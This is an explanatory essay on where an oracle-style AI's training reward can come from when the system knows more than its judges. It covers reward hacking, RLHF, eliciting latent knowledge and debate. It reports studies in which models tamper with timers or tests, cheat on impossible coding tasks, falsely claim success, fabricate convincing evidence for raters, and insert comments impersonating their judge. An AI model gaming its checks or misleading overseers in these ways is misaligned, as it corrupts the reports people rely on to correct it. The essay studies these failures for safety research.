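# Sources of training signal for a question-answering system smarter than its judges

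## What makes an answer hard to reward?

In AI research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. A present-day chatbot with no access to tools comes close to this definition. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and judged that they might be safer than unrestricted AI, though still dangerous.

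An oracle that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on what they read. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts a question-answering language model as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a prediction can change the odds of the thing it predicts. To remove the incentive to manipulate readers, Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes one oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer and another that can choose only from a short list of safe replies.

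Even a harmless oracle has to learn to answer correctly. Developers commonly teach it by giving each answer a number, called the reward or training signal, and adjusting the oracle to earn higher rewards. The judge is whatever produces the reward, such as a person, a panel, another AI model or a computer program. Ground truth is whether the answer is in fact correct, regardless of the judge's opinion. While the judge knows more than the oracle, a high reward is decent evidence that the answer is correct. Once the oracle knows more, a high reward may show only that the answer pleased the judge, but training continues to increase the reward.

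### How a reward trains a system

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human writing. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that this is a form of imitation, and that it tends towards human-level performance. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples to imitate. The system attempts a task, a judge scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned the board game Go this way, by playing against itself, and became far better than the best human players.

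The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure for language models in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each mathematics problem its system wrote 16 answers. A simple program compared each final result with the known solution, and, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* puts it plainly, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. (A second reward encouraged the required layout.) The training code then converted each score into an "advantage", a measure of how the answer did against the other 15:

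advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes word sequences with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable, within limits on how much the model can change at once. DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and no worked solutions for the model to copy. The share of problems it solved on a single try in a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

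If a judge gives all 16 answers to a problem the same score, every score equals the average and the system learns nothing from that problem. A weak judge who cannot tell the answers apart therefore provides no training signal. If the judge instead scores answers by the wrong feature, such as how confident they sound, the update reinforces that feature just as it would reinforce correctness.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk, describes the same problem in terms of hiring experts. A patient wonders whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another recommends it because it pays for itself within ten years. Suppose each expert cares only about the patient's score, which sets the fee. Both will then offer whatever the patient is likely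 to rate highly, which works only if the patient can recognise good advice. The consequences may take years to appear and be hard to interpret when they do. The patient also cannot follow the experts' full reasoning, having hired them because they know more.

The comparison to a hired expert has limits. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who gave the talk, treated pure score-seeking as a starting point and expected that a working scheme would need further assumptions about the experts. A neural network also may not want reward the way a consultant wants a fee. But training makes rewarded answers more common whatever the network wants, if it wants anything, so the comparison is good enough for working out which answers training favors.

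### Definite, checkable and recognisable answers

Toner argues that the success of reinforcement learning depends on how easily an answer can be checked, not on whether there is a single right answer. In her example, whether a certain series of reactions will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it requires a laboratory. A request for a poem that meets a list of formal constraints has no single correct answer, but it is a much better training task because a poem is easy to check against the list.

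The work needed to check an answer varies enormously. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to compute. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a hard competition problem instantly checkable, and good test cases do much the same for code, but someone has to produce them beforehand.

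An answer can also be hard to reward because the judge cannot recognise a good one on sight, which depends on the judge as much as on the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that a person can do, tasks that a person cannot do but can judge when done (such as a robot's backflip), and tasks that a person cannot even judge. Evaluating a single Go move by AlphaZero is an example of the last kind for a novice. The rules are exact and anyone can count the score when the game is over, but the novice would need to be about as strong as AlphaZero to tell whether the move is good.

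People can also recognise things correctly when nobody can write down the criteria. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of spotting a bus in a photograph, which is easy to judge but hard to define. They worry only about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Irving and colleagues note that a system trained on human labels can go beyond them by removing unsystematic errors, because random slips tend to cancel out over many examples. A bias that the judges share does not cancel out. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. If they had been scoring an oracle's answers, polling more of them would have reinforced the error.

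An answer can be hard to judge even when there is a fact of the matter. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) described the task as sorting good answers from bad when the ground truth is "out there somewhere" but the trainer usually does not have it.

### Five test questions

The following questions run from mathematics to ethics, and each causes trouble in a different place.

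| Question | Definite answer? | What would a check take? | Can a judge recognise the right answer now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this 400-page proof correct? | Yes | Long work by specialists, or a version that a computer can check | Only a few experts, and they can miss a gap |
| 2. Will this country be in recession at the end of next year? | Yes, once the asker fixes a definition | Waiting for the statistics | No |
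| 3. Would this compound slow this disease? | Yes, for a stated dose and group of patients | Laboratory work and a clinical trial | No, though experts can rule out some answers |
| 4. Which of two research plans is better? | Partly; it depends on what "better" means | Carrying out both, then comparing the results | Experts have opinions of uncertain worth |
| 5. Do we have duties to people not yet born? | Philosophers disagree | No known experiment or event would settle it | A judge can assess arguments, but has no result to compare them with |

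Someone has to run the trial before an answer about the compound can be rewarded for being true. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that when an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, its answer is useful only if people actually test the treatment on the occasions that determine the oracle's reward.

The research plans are harder to reward, because following the oracle's recommendation does not reveal whether it was right. A funder who backs the recommended plan and sees it succeed still does not know how the other would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project together with another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle by how much better its choice does. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. The method produces a numerical reward, but it requires funding a second project and still relies on human opinion.

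Ought would call Question 5 open-ended because a large part of the task is working out what counts as doing well. From here on, "open-ended" means that a question has no answer key, test or scheduled outcome. Question 4, as people normally ask it, is also open-ended until someone pays to run the comparison.

### What happens when the score is only a stand-in

Most rewards are proxies, measurable scores that developers use in place of correctness. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\* for what developers want from an answer and r̃ for the score they can compute. Training can directly optimize only r̃. Reward hacking occurs when r̃ rises while r\* stays the same or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

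A proxy can look sound for quite a while. Early in training, the system produces fairly ordinary answers, the kind the judge's standards were made for, and score and quality rise together. Stronger training finds unusual answers, for which a higher score may no longer mean a better answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to compressing many qualities into a single number, which can give very different answers the same score. A careless grader may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one. If the fabrication is easier to produce, training will tend to find it first.

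Bowkis and colleagues argue that training removes the errors a judge catches but leaves those it misses, because they score as well as correct answers. The finished system's mistakes are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. This makes a second human review after training less protective than it seems, since the reviewer probably has the same blind spots as the judge. None of this requires an intention to deceive, because it follows from selecting answers by the judge's scores.

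DeepSeek's choices are good evidence that the problem arises in practice. For mathematics and code, the company chose not to use learned reward models (neural networks that predict which answer a judge would prefer) because it had seen systems hack them during large-scale training. For general questions, which had no answer key, it did use them, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking.

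AI models can also cheat mechanical scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes models that exploited visible tests or tampered with the timer that measured their performance. It also reports that, on a benchmark of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it suggests that training has an effect but doesn't establish how large the effect is in general. Bowkis and colleagues cite higher figures from developers. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These are not everyday rates, because tasks that nobody can complete honestly are an extreme case.

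The clearest demonstration comes from artificial settings where researchers know both the visible reward and a hidden score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), AI models acted in small simulated worlds where the hidden score measured safety. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. Nobody has such a hidden score for a real oracle's answer to a hard question.

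### Four tests for a reward

Anyone who proposes a source of reward for an oracle should be able to answer four questions about it:

1. Does it track truth, or something that merely tends to accompany truth?
2. Which questions does it cover?
3. How soon does it arrive, and at what cost?
4. Does it hold up when a strong system optimises against it?

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He gives a similar list of five helpful properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check correlates tightly with quality, and it can rank solutions by degree. The list is a good guide to where AI has advanced fastest, but it leaves two gaps for an oracle that knows more than its judges. First, everyone can agree on an answer that is false, as the aether shows. Second, a check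 that correlates tightly with quality on the answers people have seen may not do so on the answers training will discover, which is why the fourth test has to be separate from the first.

The third test rules out many answers because training can require millions of scores. DeepSeek's run scored 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. At ten minutes per answer, a person would have needed some 890,000 hours to score them, which is more than 400 years of full-time work. Toner adds that harder tasks need more specialised graders, so cheap labour does not solve the problem. If scoring an answer requires a clinical trial, a single score can take years.

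DeepSeek's answer key does well on most of this. It gives a score immediately, at almost no cost, and the score closely tracks whether the final answer is correct. It is fairly hard to game, although Wang and colleagues point out that a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same 1 as a genuine derivation. Its weakness is that somebody must already know the answer, and nobody does for the five questions in the table. Without a key, the obvious substitute is to ask people which answer looks better.

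## What do human ratings reward when the raters know less than the system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on human opinion. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version in which people compared pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour. For each pair, a person picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or marked them as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. For a question-answering system, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that raters compare answers because this is often easier and more reliable than scoring a single answer.

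### From comparisons to a reward

The training code needs a number for each answer, and a comparison only says which of two answers won. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Suppose every answer has a hidden "strength", a positive number. Then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

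Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, gives

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r of B − r of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

A reward model, the kind of network that DeepSeek avoided for mathematics, learns to produce these scores by reading a question and an answer and outputting r. For each pair in the data, the training code applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the network gave that choice a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave it 27%. Reducing the total penalty over many thousands of pairs makes the network a good predictor of what raters pick. The 2017 work also allowed for a fixed rate of rater error, because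 people sometimes press the wrong button even when one option is obviously better.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself and doesn't show that an answer has passed some threshold of correctness.

The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. Developers can use its scores in reinforcement learning, or generate N answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. They usually also limit how far the system may drift from its original way of answering.

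### Approval is the target

Training on human ratings raises the rating that a reward model predicts a person would give an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this predicted rating from the rating a real person with limited time gives, and both from whether the answer is correct. The training procedure doesn't measure correctness, which rises with the predicted rating only where raters can tell right answers from wrong ones.

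Suppose two answers disagree about whether a compound would slow a disease. The raters can't tell which is right, but they pick the more confident-sounding one 70% of the time. Whether or not the confident answer is true, a reward model fitted to these choices scores it about 0.85 higher, because its formula converts that gap to a 70% preference. If nine in ten raters could spot the mistake, the correct answer would score 2.2 higher, and training would favor correct answers.

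Random mistakes are a smaller problem. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large AI model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They then added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The gains from best-of-N selection still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser.

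However, the best available gain grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. This was also a favourable case, because the same model supplied the preferences and measured the final quality, so the simulated raters had no blind spots, unlike real ones.

### Telling the truth or telling raters what they believe

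A system trained on ratings could learn to say what it has worked out to be true, or it could learn to predict what a rater would believe and say that instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the task of getting the first behaviour "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is what the system has worked out that people cannot see for themselves.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of these end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with so that it still shows the diamond. A system that predicts the footage correctly must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond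 still there?" They can supply reliable training answers only for simple scenarios, where anybody watching can tell what happened.

Two different reporters would pass this training. One, the "direct translator", translates the system's internal representation of events into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. They give the same answers in every simple scenario, so they receive the same rewards. But if a thief takes the diamond and the camera still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

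Predictable mistakes by the raters favor the human simulator further. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and get ten wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because a certain camera angle always fools them. The direct translator loses reward on those ten, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets full marks. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point with a long list of true answers that contains one error. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the list, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" does.

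Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. The two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, which is a reason to try to train honesty by rewarding true answers. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, any system that earns the best possible reward must simulate the evaluator. They also prove that training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

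One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, all of which are easy enough for the engineer to get right. The rules "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" then fit the labels equally well. The two rules differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, which was never in the training set because nobody could label it.

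The second theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to training that depends only on behaviour and treats systems with equal scores alike. It shows that good ratings alone cannot rule out the simulator, but not how likely the simulator is. Actual training procedures are biased towards some systems over others with the same score, for example towards some kinds of internal structure, and these biases might favour honesty.

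Such preferences are hard to rely on. A penalty on complexity is meant to favour reporting a fact the system already has over imitating a person's whole thought process, which should take more machinery. But the system might represent the vault atom by atom, and translating that into the word "diamond" could be more complicated than the imitation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. A reporter could satisfy that by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events a person would find plausible. Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for worst-case objections like these because they wanted a method that could not fail.

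*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more practical approach, which is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it how good each one is, and ask it in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The original problem remains, because the model's idea of an ideal evaluator may not match the truth on questions that no real evaluator can judge. But training at least gives the model examples of how judgements improve with better evaluators, so it has a trend to extend.

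### What an imperfect judge costs

The discussion so far has treated judges as either able or unable to recognise a good answer. Most are somewhere in between, and best-of-N selection offers a simple way to calculate how much their weakness worsens the results. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove the result below.

Measure the quality of an answer, and the judge's score for it, in standard deviations above or below the average answer. Assume both follow a bell curve and that their correlation is ρ (rho). A perfect judge has ρ = 1 and a useless one has ρ = 0. Under these assumptions the quality of any answer splits into two parts:

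quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise is everything about the answer's quality that the judge misses, and it has no connection with the score. The judge picks the answer with the highest score out of N. Since the choice depends only on scores, the noise in the winning answer is zero on average, as it is for any other answer. That leaves

expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected highest score among N

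The highest of 100 scores is the largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve, so it averages 2.51. A judge with ρ = 0.5 who chooses among 100 answers therefore gets an expected quality of 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25. A perfect judge gets about the same expected quality by choosing among 6 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Expected quality with a perfect judge | Expected quality at ρ = 0.5 | Answers a perfect judge would need to match the weaker one |
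|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | about 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | about 12 |

At ρ = 0.2, a choice among 100 answers is worth 0.50, which is less than a perfect judge gets from two. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a simple formula for very large numbers of answers, in which the weaker judge needs N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect judge choosing among N. At ρ = 0.5 that is N⁴, or 1,296 answers to match 6. The exact calculation gives a little over 100, so the formula greatly overstates how many answers the weaker judge needs at realistic sizes.

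In this model, a weak judge slows progress but never reverses it. Any ρ above zero gives some improvement, and more answers always help. Experiments, however, have found that progress can reverse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

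Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the fall in a task where a computer could check every result, which was to find a four-step arithmetic program that matched a set of examples. Running a program showed how many of the examples it matched, while a deliberately shallow learned judge scored it only on which operations appeared and in what order. A random program matched about 8% of the examples. Picking the best of 2,048 programs by running them raised this to 83%. When the shallow judge chose instead, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to about 10% at 2,048, even though the judge's scores kept rising.

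The bell-curve model doesn't predict this fall because it assumes that the link between score and quality is the same for extreme answers as for ordinary ones. The fall doesn't always happen, since results under a weak judge levelled off in a larger set of possible programs. When language models did the judging, some with a correlation of only about 0.12 delivered 74% of a perfect judge's benefit from 32 candidates, because they were better at picking out the top answers than their overall correlation suggested. The formula helps explain why judge quality matters, but it is a poor predictor of particular results.

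Reddy M and Karmakar also found that selecting answers by the judge's score did more damage than trying to persuade the judge. In one of their tests with language-model judges, a model that tried to persuade the judge to give higher scores failed. Choosing the highest-scored attempts from a pool of ordinary, honest ones was enough to produce a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the real result.

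### Does training on ratings mislead people?

Gao and colleagues studied an artificial judge, and Wen and colleagues tested whether real people are fooled too. The second study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, used two tasks for which the researchers already had the right answers. In the reading task, a model read a long passage, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the researchers used a thorough set of tests (34 per problem on average) to check whether it worked.

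They trained the reading model in two runs, one with a reward model built from human judgments of this kind of task and one with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters instead. The raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the set.

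Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether each answer or program came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
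|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed the full set. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not putting in less effort. When the researchers rewarded true correctness in a comparison run, correctness rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people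 far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

The reading results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the study's code cut the passages off after a few hundred words. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient to answer the question. The model in training therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, couldn't recognise one. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

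They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave the full story to both sides. This required a newer language model that could handle long texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it stayed close to 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full story to learn the task. But even with the shortened passages, true accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. Something about the newer model or its instructions had removed that pattern, and the researchers did not have the computing budget to find out what.

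Wen and colleagues replied, in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers shorten texts in the same way. Imitating such raters is reasonable, but the model's side of the setup is harder to defend, at least as evidence about systems that know more than their judges. The human raters could consult a reference passage, while the model had mostly trained on fragments too short to answer from. Such a model has no hidden knowledge to report honestly, so it can improve at little except bluffing.

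In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the task-specific reward model, though that model also lacked the passage and they expect the same problem there. They did only an exploratory check of the programming task, where they found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited how long a program could be. That limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The programming result has stronger support than the reading results, but it rests on ten students and one small model.

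The general claim that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead still holds. Chandna and colleagues call it clearly true and add that this has already happened in deployed products that trained on their users' reactions. The human measurements also still show that people can become worse judges of a model as it trains. However, the study can no longer support an estimate of how often ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has this effect. Chandna and colleagues' corrected run also shows that ratings work well when the judge has the information to recognise a right answer and the system has the information to find one.

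### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some researchers try to strengthen the judge, for instance by having AI systems criticise each other's answers. Another option is to ask people only for the judgements they can make reliably. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can confidently rule out heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* how to use such statements, which they call complementary labels.

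The method needs a multiple-choice question with K options and one specialist per option. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

Suppose the system's true accuracy is A, and q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer lands on it with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). So the system hits a ruled-out option on a fraction (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1) of the questions, and rearranging gives

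A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and no one needs to know any of the correct answers to calculate this.

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is just under 4 in the example above, but 71 with 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time. The method therefore needs fewer labels when the system is more accurate.

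Yin and colleagues tried the method on standard tests with known answers. On a set of medical licensing questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.67% over three runs, against 92.66% from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, the average was 77.0% against 78.0%, but single runs varied by about 12 points. Combining complementary and ordinary labels, with more weight on whichever was more precise, gave steadier estimates. Complementary labels did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, where they gave an estimate of 11% and ordinary labels gave 19%.

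They also used the estimate as a kind of training signal. Two programs that automatically search for good ways to combine language model calls used it to select designs. These designs beat hand-made ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and the classification of medical abstracts. The researchers tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. No specialists took part in any of these experiments. The labels came from the known answers, so they contained none of the overconfidence or overlap between fields that real experts would bring.

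Of the earlier test questions, the one about whether a compound would slow a disease seems the best suited, since experts can already rule out some answers to it. But it is a yes-or-no question, so ruling out one answer is the same as knowing the right one. Someone would first have to recast it, say as a choice among five ways the compound might act in the body, each with its own specialist. For a 400-page proof, there are specialists but no list of options to choose among. An expert in one area who finds a false step has refuted the proof as written, but finding none clears only a few chapters. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not apply to open-ended problems that are hard to break into options. The right answer must also be on the list, and an oracle that knows more than its judges may have found one that nobody thought to include.

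## Can debate and critique help weaker judges?

A judge who cannot find the mistake in a long answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. Few people can check a 400-page proof, but if a critic claims that a formula on page 212 fails when n is 2, the judge only has to do one small calculation. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 debate proposal on this difference between finding a mistake and recognising one. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a true answer is the best way to win even if the judge could not have found it alone. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measure a debate design by the accuracy of the answer that persuades the judge most.

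### Three formats

In consultancy, one AI model, the consultant, argues for an answer. The judge reads the argument, sometimes asks questions, and decides whether to accept the answer. Researchers use this format as a baseline because it resembles ordinary training on ratings, where the judge hears only from the system being judged. In some experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer, which may be wrong. In "open" consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer.

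The second format adds a critic, often a copy of the model that answers the question (the proposer). The proposer answers, the critic responds, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the answer is correct. If the judge's verdict serves as a training reward, the critic's reward can be one minus the proposer's. For example, if the judge considers the exchange eight times and accepts the answer six times, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

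In a two-sided debate, two models defend opposite answers. They write their opening statements at the same time because judges may favour whoever speaks second. They then read each other's statements and reply for a fixed number of rounds, after which the judge picks a winner.

Many early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, the debaters argued about a science-fiction story that only they had read. Debate helped, but perhaps mostly because the debaters supplied missing evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) also tested judges that had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, and the results were more mixed. This is closer to the oracle's case, since its judges may have all the documents and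 still not understand the answer.

### When a critic improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They used five pairings of models. In each, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker model was the judge. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic was free to agree with the answer, and the baseline was open consultancy, so neither format forced a model to defend something it had judged false.

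Simple accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything. If 70% of the answers are correct, that judge is right 70% of the time without detecting a single error. The researchers therefore scored the judge separately on correct and wrong answers, using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For wrong answers, precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for correct ones. The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

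| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
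| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and left their rejection rate for correct answers about the same. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer reinforces it.

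Critiques helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Every strong model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help, so that advantage alone was not enough. Those two didn't help because they classified answers only about as well as the judges they were paired with did unaided.

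In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the critic's ability looks like a rough ceiling on the judge's. The critic shouldn't issue the verdict itself because it is a copy of the system being judged, so the arrangement is only as trustworthy as the judge's own checking.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help judges as much as debate did, so the gain from debate didn't come just from reading more text.

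Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful ones, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also summarise the results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* as a minimum level of capability for the judge. If that is right, debate helps a weaker judge who can still follow the argument, but may do little for one who is much weaker.

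### Debate as a training reward

Better verdicts on a fixed set of answers do not guarantee better training, because the system will adapt to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They used an answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on it directly.

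Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its answers. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of answers contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in ordinary preference training, led to even faster reward hacking.

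In the debate version, the same model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. Its peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

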